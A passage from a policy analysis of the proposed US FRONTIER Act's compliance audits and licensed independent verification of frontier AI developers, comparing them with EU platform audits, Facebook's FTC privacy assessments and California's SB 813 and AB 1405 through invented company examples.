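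A developer that broke its framework for 60 days could owe up to $60 million under the federal bill. In Illinois, it would owe at most $1 million if a court treated the breach as a single first violation. The Illinois fine would be less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers, so a developer would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a bad report than about the fine.

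Illinois also lets developers comply by meeting a federal law that the state's emergency management agency designates as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require outside audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and that cover risk assessments and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act might not qualify, because its audit is narrower.

### A worked example

Birch, the invented company with $1 billion a year in revenue, would need a compliance audit under both laws. Suppose Birch promises in its framework that staff will run a named biological-weapons test before each release, on the exact version customers will receive, and that a safety committee will block any model that scores above 20%. During the year, Birch releases four new models and 20 updates.

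The auditor first needs a complete list of releases. Deployment logs and public announcements are better sources than a list from the safety team, because a team that forgot to test an update may also leave it off the list. For each release, the auditor looks for a dated test record and compares the digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the version on Birch's servers. It checks the test settings, the score, and whether the committee met before the release. It might also rerun the test on one or two models to see whether the scores are similar.

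Because there are only 24 releases, the auditor can and should check them all. If staff skipped the test on two of the 20 updates, an auditor who picked six updates at random would miss both 48% of the time. Even a sample of 12 would miss both 15% of the time. Sampling makes more sense for events that happen thousands of times a year, such as requests for access to model weights.

These checks depend on records that staff made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late. The point about records seems right, because Section 4 requires developers to keep the audit report and whatever they redact, but does not generally require them to log how staff ran a test or reached a decision. If Birch's committee cleared a model in an unrecorded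 conversation, the auditor can only ask the people present what they remember.

Suppose the auditor finds four problems:

- The committee's chair signed one set of minutes a day late, though the committee had met before the release.
- Staff tested one model two weeks before its release, and engineers continued training it afterwards.
- Staff skipped two updates because they thought them too small to count as releases.
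- One model scored 26%, and the chief executive released it over the committee's objection.

The late signature is trivial and the chief executive's override is clearly material. The outdated test and the skipped updates are harder to classify, and the bill gives no guidance on them. A sensible rule would treat a deviation as material if it could have changed a release decision. The outdated test would then count, because two more weeks of training could have raised the score. The skipped updates would also count, unless the auditor could show that they hadn't made the model more dangerous. The percentage of releases tested would be a poor guide. Birch ran the test for 22 of its 24 releases, but a single dangerous model among the other two could cause a disaster.

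Now suppose Birch had promised only to "conduct appropriate testing of significant new models and take the results into account".

| What happened | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested an outdated version | Material deviation | No clear deviation, since staff did test the model |
| Staff skipped two updates | Probably material | No deviation if Birch considered them insignificant |
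| The chief executive released a model that scored 26% | Material deviation | No deviation if the executive considered the score |

Birch behaves the same way in both cases, but it passes the audit under the vague promise. A good auditor would still criticise its internal controls but would have no clear deviation to report. Penalising developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The main protection against this is the Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements would have to be specific enough for an auditor to test.

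Birch could also change its precise promise when it became inconvenient. If a model scored 26%, Birch could raise the limit to 30% and release the model the next day. It would have 30 days to publish a justification, so customers might use the model for weeks before seeing one. The auditor would find that Birch had complied with the framework in force on the day of release. A careful auditor would list each change to the framework beside the releases that followed, but section 4(c) doesn't require this.

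### The EU's audits of large platforms

Developers have not yet undergone these audits, so the closest evidence comes from other outside checks on technology companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies pay for the audits, which check their compliance with the law's duties and with any codes of conduct they have joined.

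Some of those duties are concrete, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, but others are open-ended. A platform must assess the risks its service poses to elections, children and much else, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. For the open-ended duties, an Article 37 auditor therefore has to judge whether the platform has done enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave that kind of judgment to a licensed body.

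The European rules are stricter than section 4(c) in several respects. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance. It must not have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the preceding 12 months. If the audit is not fully positive, the company has a month to report what it is doing about the recommendations, and it must justify any it rejects.

Companies published the first reports in late November 2024 and a second set a year later. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's foundation hired Holistic AI, which specializes in auditing AI systems.

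Auditors reach a separate conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty procedure gets the same overall opinion as one that neglects most of its duties. Negative overall opinions were common in the first round, and X received one. Counting the separate conclusions would be more informative, provided that auditors divided up the duties in the same way. Without a verified count for each round, it isn't possible to say whether compliance improved between 2024 and 2026.

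The open-ended duties gave auditors the most difficulty. The law doesn't specify how much reduction in risk is enough, and auditors' first reports noted the lack of settled standards. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor with no better benchmark is likely to rely on the platform's.

Critics expected problems before any reports appeared. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that platforms could capture auditors who depend on a few very large clients. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann argued in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditing firms might crowd out more ambitious technical methods with standardised procedures and layers of subcontractors. The accounting firms' large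 share of the first round of audits fits that prediction, though it doesn't show that their work was shallow.

The Commission hasn't relied on the audits to find violations. It opened a case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first reports, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. These failures are fairly concrete, and an auditor ought to be able to find them. But a regulator with its own investigators can act without waiting for an audit and, unlike an auditor, can impose a fine.

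Compliance auditors under the FRONTIER Act avoid the hardest part of the European auditors' job because a framework with stated limits gives them something definite to check.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's experience is more worrying, because its examiner gave it a clean result during one of the best-known privacy failures of the period. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Facebook over charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. The settlement required Facebook to set up a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its examiner.

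In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, began using a personality-quiz app to collect data on Facebook users, up to 87 million of them by Facebook's later estimate. Most had never used the app but were friends of someone who had. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew of this by December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported it.

The collection began during the period covered by PwC's 2013–2015 assessment, and the *Guardian* report came out during the next assessment period, which ended in February 2017. PwC's assessment for that later period concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. The affair became a public scandal 13 months after the period ended.

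Part of the failure came from the standard that PwC applied. Until 2015, Facebook's own rules let apps collect data about users' friends, so an examiner who checked only whether Facebook followed its rules would have had no reason to object. The FTC's order required the assessor to go further and explain how the controls suited the company's size and the sensitivity of the data. But PwC measured the controls against the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. Chris Hoofnagle's *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) had already explained that the examined company largely defines the standard in such an assessment.

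Kogan's transfer of the data to another company, by contrast, broke Facebook's rules. PwC could hardly have observed the transfer itself, but it could have tested how Facebook supervised developers. The FTC later alleged that Facebook gave developers access without screening them and enforced its rules unevenly, partly according to how much money a developer brought in. By 2017, Facebook had known about Kogan's transfer for more than a year, so an examiner who asked for all known violations by developers and checked the answer against internal records would have had a fair chance of finding the case.

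That failure looks like the result of weak examination, though Facebook may have withheld information that PwC needed. Megan Gray, in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), criticised these assessments for relying heavily on management's assertions.

The FTC changed the rules in a 2019 settlement, under which Facebook also paid $5 billion. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that these posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, contested the FTC's wider case. The privacy programme had also changed since 2017, which makes the comparison imperfect,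 but it suggests that an examiner's instructions make a real difference to what the examiner finds.

Section 4(c) would improve on Facebook's 2012 order by giving the auditor explicit access to staff and systems and requiring it to describe its methods. It lacks the 2019 order's rules against relying on management's word and misleading the examiner, but Congress could add both in a sentence or two. Those rules would make it harder for a developer to hide a skipped test, but they wouldn't help if the developer's framework permitted something dangerous, as Facebook's rules once permitted apps to collect data about users' friends.

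## How does ongoing assessment by a licensed body work?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would assess a very large frontier developer's framework and governance, and how the developer monitors risk and responds to the risks it finds. The rules are in sections 3(c) and 5 of the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

A developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licenses an IVO that has room for a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The duty would never begin if no suitable body applied for a licence. If the Under Secretary finished the licensing rules in six months, as the bill requires, and granted the first licence six months later, a developer could wait another year before hiring an IVO. The first report might arrive six months after that, two and a half years after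 enactment.

### Getting and keeping a licence

An applicant would have to give the Under Secretary a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that a developer had carried it out, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models change. The plan would also list the technical qualifications of the applicant's staff and name any subcontractors. An IVO could give a subcontractor a specialised task, such as testing a model on pathogens, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

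The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves how much independence is enough to rules on conflicts of interest, which must make IVOs report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. Hard cases will include a non-profit whose donors made their money from shares in an AI company, or a firm whose best testers recently left an AI company.

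The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No plan could meet a literal reading of this requirement, because an IVO makes recommendations and doesn't control the models. Officials would probably ask instead whether the plan's methods would reveal inadequate safeguards. They could get advice from expert panels on particular risks, which seems necessary because few government offices employ specialists in both pathogens and cyberattacks.

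The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it failed to meet its obligations under section 5

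The fourth ground makes an IVO answerable for results as well as procedure. After such a failure, the IVO keeps its licence only if it can show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the failure happened because the developer did not take that action rather than through any fault in the IVO's own work.

An IVO could lose its licence on this ground without any attack or accident, because the mitigation has already failed if the IVO missed a flaw that left a safeguard inadequate. An attack also wouldn't prove that the mitigation had been inadequate, since even a small risk sometimes comes true. The bill counts only foreseeable risks as catastrophic risks, so an IVO shouldn't lose its licence over a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

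The exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report every weakness it finds, because it gets no protection for any it leaves out. This should discourage cover-ups, but it might also produce long lists of minor recommendations that make the important ones easy to miss.

Revocation is a harsh penalty for some of the other grounds. An IVO whose methods have become obsolete may not have acted dishonestly, and a deadline for updating them would often be enough. The bill doesn't list any lesser penalty, although the Under Secretary could perhaps create one by regulation. It also doesn't specify how quickly a developer must replace an IVO that loses its licence.

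### From the report to the developer's reply

An IVO would have access on request to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would decide how often to report based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report would describe the methods and materials used, assess whether the mitigation is adequate, and recommend any corrective action needed. A lead partner would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

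The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a developer can't suppress a critical report before officials see it. But Section 5 doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and the two could negotiate changes to it. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to keep each draft and the developer's comments on it.

To see how the deadlines work, suppose Elm, the invented company in the top tier, relies on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, and the IVO's testers get past it in 30 of 100 attempts. The IVO recommends a second filter. Until that filter works, the IVO wants Elm to answer advanced biology questions only for users whose identity Elm has checked. Elm agrees to add the filter but refuses to restrict access in the meantime.

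| Date | What happens | Deadline in the July text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to Elm and the Under Secretary | At least one report every six months |
| 15 March | Elm tells the IVO that it will add the filter by June but won't restrict access | 14 days after Elm receives the report |
| 22 March | The IVO gives Elm its opinion that this response is inadequate | 7 days after the IVO receives Elm's reply |
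| 31 March | Elm sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report with a summary | 30 days after Elm receives the report |
| 20 April | The IVO learns of a trick that would defeat both filters, and determines that its recommendations are no longer adequate | None |
| 27 April | The IVO sends Elm and the Under Secretary a supplemental report | 7 days after the IVO's determination |
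| 4 May | Elm tells the IVO what it will do | 7 days after Elm receives the supplemental report |
| 11 May | The IVO gives Elm a new opinion | 7 days after the IVO receives Elm's reply |
| 18 May | Elm sends its response and the new opinion to the Under Secretary | 21 days after Elm receives the supplemental report |
| 1 September | The IVO's next regular report is due | Six months after the last one |

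The IVO must also submit a supplemental report if it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, or that something the developer told the government in a post-assessment report is no longer true. For example, if Elm missed its June date for the second filter, the IVO would have seven days to report this after determining that Elm's statement was no longer true.

The public would learn much less than the Under Secretary. Elm has to publish a redacted version of the March report, but it does not have to publish the IVO's opinion of its response or the supplemental report. A customer reading Elm's website in April would know that the filter had a problem but not that the IVO considered Elm's solution inadequate. There is a good reason to keep a trick for defeating the filters secret, but withholding the IVO's conclusion is harder to justify, because Elm could publish it in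 one sentence without helping an attacker.

If an official thinks Elm has redacted too much of the March report, the Under Secretary can review the redactions and must decide within 30 days whether they were justified. The bill doesn't specify what Elm would have to do if they weren't justified.

### Does the developer have to fix the problem?

The July text doesn't make clear whether Elm would have to follow the IVO's recommendations. Section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations", but its specific duties are about telling the IVO and the Under Secretary what the developer has done or plans to do. Section 3(c) tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules could make some fixes compulsory for developers. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, so a developer could argue that it refers only to corrective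 action by an IVO that wants to keep its licence.

Elm would still be under some pressure to act. It could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a reporting deadline, or making a material misrepresentation in a post-assessment report. If it wrote the IVO's recommendation into its own framework, section 4 would require it to comply. But a developer that openly rejected a recommendation and filed its reports on time might not break any rule.

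The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check the IVO's findings, see whether Elm had carried out the recommendations, or examine a significant change in risk. The bill allows the Under Secretary to require a report from "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one Elm hired. A different IVO could provide a useful second opinion if officials suspected the first had been careless.

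Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The revisions Trahan outlined in November apparently go in that direction by letting federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would fix the most serious weakness in section 5, though how well it works depends largely on how bad a safeguard must be before officials can step in.

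### Referral for an emergency order

If the IVO determined on 20 April that Elm's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by 23 April. The Secretary wouldn't have to act, but could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. Elm would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

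A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Elm would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

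The bill may define "imminent" too broadly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a *risk* of mass harm. On a literal reading, any catastrophic risk that exists today is already "present", so an IVO would have to make a referral whenever it found that a model's risk outweighed its benefits, even if an attack was unlikely for years. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and Fathom seems to assume that reading when it asks for earlier intervention. But the definition should be clearer, because an IVO has 72 hours to act and its licence is at stake.

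### When do benefits outweigh catastrophic risk?

An IVO has to judge whether mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The natural method is to multiply the size of each possible benefit and harm by its probability, then compare the totals.

Suppose Elm's new model would bring $20 billion in benefits a year. With Elm's safeguards, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses the model in an attack that kills 100,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the attack would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is 1% of that, or $10 billion a year. The benefits are twice as large, so the mitigation is acceptable.

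Many people would be alarmed to learn that a safety standard allowed a 1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths. The standard allows this because it compares total benefits with total risk, so a model that was twice as useful could be twice as dangerous and still pass.

The standard also doesn't depend on how cheaply the developer could reduce the risk further. A $5 million filter that cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% would save $9 billion a year in expected losses. But Elm already meets the standard without the filter, so an IVO could not call it necessary. British health and safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a similar rule here would almost certainly require the filter.

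Two competent IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly benefits | Expected yearly loss | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| The chance of an attack is 3%, not 1% | $20 billion | $30 billion | No |
| Only benefits beyond those of Elm's previous model count | $4 billion | $10 billion | No |
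| There is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people | $20 billion | $110 billion | No |

The chance of an attack is a question of fact, but there is very little data on it. An IVO could test how much the model helps people without training, estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, and ask experts how many of those people would succeed. Careful assessors could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of three.

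The chance of a pandemic is even harder to estimate. In this example, a yearly chance of more than 1 in 10,000 would change the verdict, and no test of a model could distinguish that from 1 in 100,000. An IVO's conclusion could therefore depend mainly on how it treats a very unlikely outcome whose probability it can't measure.

How to count benefits is mostly a policy question. The bill doesn't specify whether to compare a model with its predecessor or with having no model, whether the developer's profits count, or over what period to add up the benefits. IVOs will mostly employ experts in weapons, security and AI, who have no special ability to forecast economic gains, so they may rely on a forecast from the developer, which has an obvious reason to make it generous.

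Elm could similarly argue that its model adds little risk if a rival's model already gives the same help with weapons. The bill seems to rule out that argument, because it excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source *other than* another general-purpose AI model. But it also limits the weapons category to "assistance that is not publicly available", which Elm's lawyers could use to support the argument.

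The word "ensure" could matter as much as any of these numbers. If an IVO puts the chance of an attack between 0.3% and 3%, with a best guess of 1%, Elm would pass on the best guess but fail on the highest estimate. "Adequate to ensure" suggests a margin of safety, but the bill doesn't say how large.

In practice, IVOs will probably use simpler tests, such as whether a filter can withstand 200 hours of attack by experts. This is sensible, but someone still has to justify why 200 hours is enough. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to settle the policy questions: how to value deaths, which benefits to count, and how cautious to be when evidence is limited. IVOs would still disagree about the science, but if they also had to state their main assumptions in their reports, officials could see why they disagreed.

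### Competing on method or on leniency

The bill lets IVOs choose their own methods because nobody yet knows the best way to assess a frontier model. This follows Hadfield and Clark's theory of regulatory markets, in which government sets the outcome and IVOs compete on method. Fathom argues that testing methods written into a statute would soon be out of date, and that competing IVOs could keep improving theirs. One IVO might automate most of its tests while another places experts inside the company. If the automated tests found the same flaws at lower cost and with less disruption, developers would choose them and other IVOs would have to catch up.

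The July text requires the Under Secretary to approve every element of an IVO's plan, so officials would need to judge methods as well as outcomes. Judging methods requires some of the expertise that the theory assumes government lacks. Still, judging a few plans with help from expert panels is probably easier than writing one set of detailed tests for the whole industry.

A more serious objection is that IVOs may compete by being lenient. Their customers are the developers, who want assessments that are quick, cheap and favourable. Standards could slip even if no assessor takes a bribe or knowingly bends a judgement. Suppose two IVOs use different methods, and one estimates the chance of an attack at 1% while the other estimates it at 3%. Elm would pass with the first and fail with the second, so it has a strong reason to hire the first. The stricter IVO would then lose business and might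 eventually revise its methods or close.

Fathom answers that the government can revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. This deters careless work, especially because the bill would protect IVOs from most lawsuits, leaving the licence as the main thing they could lose. But results would be slow to show that an IVO had been too lenient. The chance of five years without an attack is 86% if the true risk is 3% a year and 95% if it is 1%, so five such years would be weak evidence of which of the two IVOs was right.

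Officials would need faster evidence, such as a user getting past a safeguard without causing harm, or a serious safety incident that the developer stops in time. The best source would probably be a second assessment by another IVO, which the Under Secretary can order but doesn't have to. If the Under Secretary chose some reports at random for a repeat assessment each year, officials would fairly quickly notice an IVO that consistently found fewer problems than its competitors. The second IVO would need protection from retaliation, because the developer might be a future client.

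Even then, revoking a licence could be difficult. If only two or three IVOs existed, removing one might leave a developer without an assessor, so officials would hesitate. The threat of revocation is also weaker against an IVO whose assumptions are generous but still within the range experts consider reasonable. Minimum requirements for assessments would address that problem better, because they would narrow the range of assumptions an IVO could choose.

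### California's voluntary version

California already has a law on IVOs, SB 813. It became law on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which covers AI auditors in general (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO in California would have a very different role from one under the FRONTIER Act.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result.

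SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". It applies to AI systems generally, with no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. The grounds for suspending an IVO include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, but not the failure of a system it assessed. California has therefore adopted official recognition of assessors, but not the fixed outcome that is central to the theory of having them compete on method.

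A developer that hires an IVO anyway gains a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use the audit as evidence that it was careful, but a court could still find it liable. An earlier version of the bill may have offered more. A summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes possible protection from liability for developers of certified models. The January 2026 version would also have created a state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source.

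Before the bill's final passage, BSA, a software trade group, objected that the state might favour particular methods too early and create an expectation that companies need a state-designated IVO. The second concern has some force even though participation is voluntary, because once a court can consider an audit, lawyers may advise their clients to get one, and insurers or large customers may start to ask for it. This pressure would be useful if the audits were good, but if the standards were weak, companies would be paying mainly for something to show a court.

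AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors must avoid financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with a company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would have banned them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy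 board investigates complaints against them.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials do | License IVOs | Designate IVOs | Register AI auditors |
| Responsible office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Must assessors take part? | Yes, to assess very large developers under section 5 | No | Yes, to sell covered AI audits |
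| Must developers hire one? | Yes, if very large | No | The digest mentions no such duty |
| What a developer gains | Compliance with a legal duty | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit | Some information about the auditor |

Both laws would probably survive even the July text's ban on new state obligations for developers, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors. A firm could therefore hold a federal licence, a California designation and a place on California's registry, each with its own rules on independence.

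## Do the largest developers face both checks, and should they?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would face both the compliance audit in section 4 and the IVO's adequacy assessment in section 5. Section 6 requires a very large frontier developer to meet every requirement that applies to a large one, "except as otherwise expressly provided", and neither section 4 nor section 5 has an exception for the top tier. The office's official summary also says that each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

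The definition of a large frontier developer sets minimum figures for revenue and AI spending but no upper limit. A very large developer therefore also counts as a large one, so the audit duty would apply to it even without section 6.

The largest developers appear to face both checks, because section 5 would make little sense if each tier had only its own. Section 4 requires large developers to write a frontier AI framework. If section 4's duties did not apply to the top tier, the largest companies would have to hire an IVO to assess a framework that no rule required them to write. A company that skipped the audit because it already had an IVO would risk daily penalties that could reach $365 million over a year.

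Some descriptions of the bill can suggest that each tier faces only one check. King writes that a large developer, "unlike" a very large one, needs an auditor merely to certify compliance, while only very large developers have an IVO judge their safety practices. Both statements are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the IVO replaces the auditor. Elsewhere in the essay, King writes that large developers "add on" a compliance audit to the bottom tier's duties, which better conveys that the duties accumulate. Saxena instead overstates who needs IVO review, listing it among the duties of companies that train frontier models without limiting it to the top tier.

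### Where the two checks overlap

The bill requires the developer to report a finding that it doesn't clearly require the IVO to make. It defines an assessment as a review of adequacy, and its list of required contents for the IVO's report doesn't include whether the developer followed its framework. But the developer must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a post-assessment report, and section 5(g)(3) requires that report to summarise "the IVO's determination regarding the developer's conformance with its frontier AI framework".

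This could be a leftover from the June discussion draft, under which IVOs would have checked compliance as well. Other parts of the July text look hastily edited. For example, it cites its own definitions by letter although they are numbered, and it mentions companies "subject to sections 5 and 6" although section 6 contains no check of its own. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to settle whether the finding on conformance requires a full examination or just a paragraph based on what the IVO happened to notice.

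Even without that clause, an IVO would have to do some compliance work. Suppose the framework of Elm, the invented company in the top tier, requires a filter on questions about biological weapons. The filter reduces risk only if Elm's engineers have switched it on, so an IVO can't judge Elm's safeguards from the framework alone. The auditor must assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority, and the IVO has to consider the same question when it assesses governance.

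| Question about Elm | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff run the promised weapons test before each release? | Yes | Probably, for the finding on conformance |
| Is the test hard enough? | No | Yes |
| Can the safety committee really stop a release? | Yes, as an internal control | Yes, as part of governance |
| Does the filter stop skilled attackers? | Only if the framework promises a result | Yes |
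| Do the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? | No | Yes |

A third outsider might be involved. Section 4(a) requires a developer to explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether its models will exceed the risk thresholds and how well its safeguards work. Elm could probably give that job to its IVO, because the clause doesn't require a separate firm. The compliance auditor would then have to check whether Elm had used the IVO as its framework described.

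The two examiners could also disagree. Suppose the auditor concludes in May that Elm substantially complied with its framework, and the IVO determines in June that it did not. Both could be right, since they may have looked at different months, and the auditor may accept lapses as substantial compliance that the IVO would record in a finding on conformance. The bill has no procedure for reconciling their conclusions. The Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue, and a court would decide whether Elm had broken its framework.

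The public might see only the favourable finding. Elm must publish redacted copies of the auditor's report and the IVO's assessment report, but its post-assessment report goes only to the Under Secretary. If the IVO's finding on conformance appeared only in the post-assessment report, a customer would read that Elm had complied and never learn that a licensed expert disagreed. A sentence requiring the IVO to include that finding in its assessment report would fix this.

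### Could one firm do both jobs?

Sections 4 and 5 don't forbid Elm from hiring the same firm as auditor and IVO. A licensed IVO would normally meet the bill's conditions for an auditor. Section 4(c) expressly allows a developer to pay its auditor, so an ordinary fee probably doesn't count as a forbidden financial interest, though an official might argue that a large assessment contract does.

The Under Secretary could decide by regulation whether an IVO may also perform its client's compliance audit. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. These could bar an IVO from selling its client any other service, including the audit, or let it do both on conditions such as separate teams. If the rules don't address the question, developers will probably be free to hire the same firm for both.

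Elm might prefer to use a single firm for both checks because it would have to explain its systems only once. The firm would also understand the framework well by the time it audited compliance. However, the firm's judgement could suffer because it would be checking how Elm carried out the firm's own recommendations, and it would have two contracts to lose if it upset Elm.

The first problem is less serious than it sounds. If the firm had recommended a second filter and Elm had promised to install it but didn't, the firm would have good reason to report the failure, because the report would be its defence if officials tried to revoke its IVO licence. The firm would find it harder to admit that a filter it had recommended, and that Elm had installed as promised, was a bad idea. But that is a question about adequacy, and the IVO would face the same embarrassment if another firm did the audit.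 The second contract is the stronger reason to keep the two roles separate.

As a compromise, the IVO could subcontract the examination of test records to Elm's compliance auditor. The auditor would examine the records once, and the IVO would use the results for its own finding on conformance. The conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs would apply to the auditor's share of the work. This would save time, but both findings on compliance would rest on the same examination, so their agreement would add little assurance.

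### When would each check begin?

Suppose a new Congress passed the July text unchanged and it became law on 1 March 2027. Suppose also that Elm already qualified as very large, that officials wrote their rules on time, and that the first IVO able to take on a client got its licence a year after enactment.

| Date | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | Minimum requirements for frameworks are due | Licensing rules for IVOs are due |
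| 1 March 2028 | Elm must have a framework and an auditor | The first IVO gets its licence |
| 1 March 2029 | Elm must hire an auditor for the second year | Elm must have hired an IVO |
| 1 September 2029 | The second audit is probably under way | The first assessment report is due, if the IVO started on 1 March |

Elm would have only an auditor for a year. The audit duty begins one year after enactment, and the assessment duty begins one year after the first available IVO is licensed. A company that already qualifies when the bill becomes law would therefore have only the audit for as long as it takes, from enactment, to license that IVO. If the licence took two and a half years, the top tier would have only the audit for that long.

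This is a strong reason not to exempt the largest developers from the audit, at least at the start. If they were exempt, a middle-tier company like Birch would have an auditor from March 2028, while Elm would have no compulsory outside check for another year or more.

A company could also have to hire both examiners at once. Cedar, which has spent $12 billion on AI but sells nothing, might merge with a company that had $20 billion in sales over the past 36 months. If the two counted as affiliates, Cedar would move from the bottom tier to the top one on the first day of the next month. Once the system was running, Cedar would have 90 days to write a framework and hire an auditor and an IVO. That is very little time for a company that has never had an outside examiner, and the bill has no extension for such cases.

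### How many reports would there be in a normal year?

The table counts the documents the two checks would produce in a year with no emergency, if the IVO reported every six months and recommended some change each time. A published summary and the redacted report attached to it count as one document, and copies sent to other officials don't count.

| Document | From the audit | From the assessment |
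|---|---|---|
| Examiner's report | 1 | 2 |
| Elm's reply to the examiner | 0 | 2 |
| Examiner's opinion on the reply | 0 | 2 |
| Elm's post-assessment report to the Under Secretary | 0 | 2 |
| Published summary and redacted report | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 10 |

Each supplemental report from the IVO, with the replies that follow it, would add four more documents.

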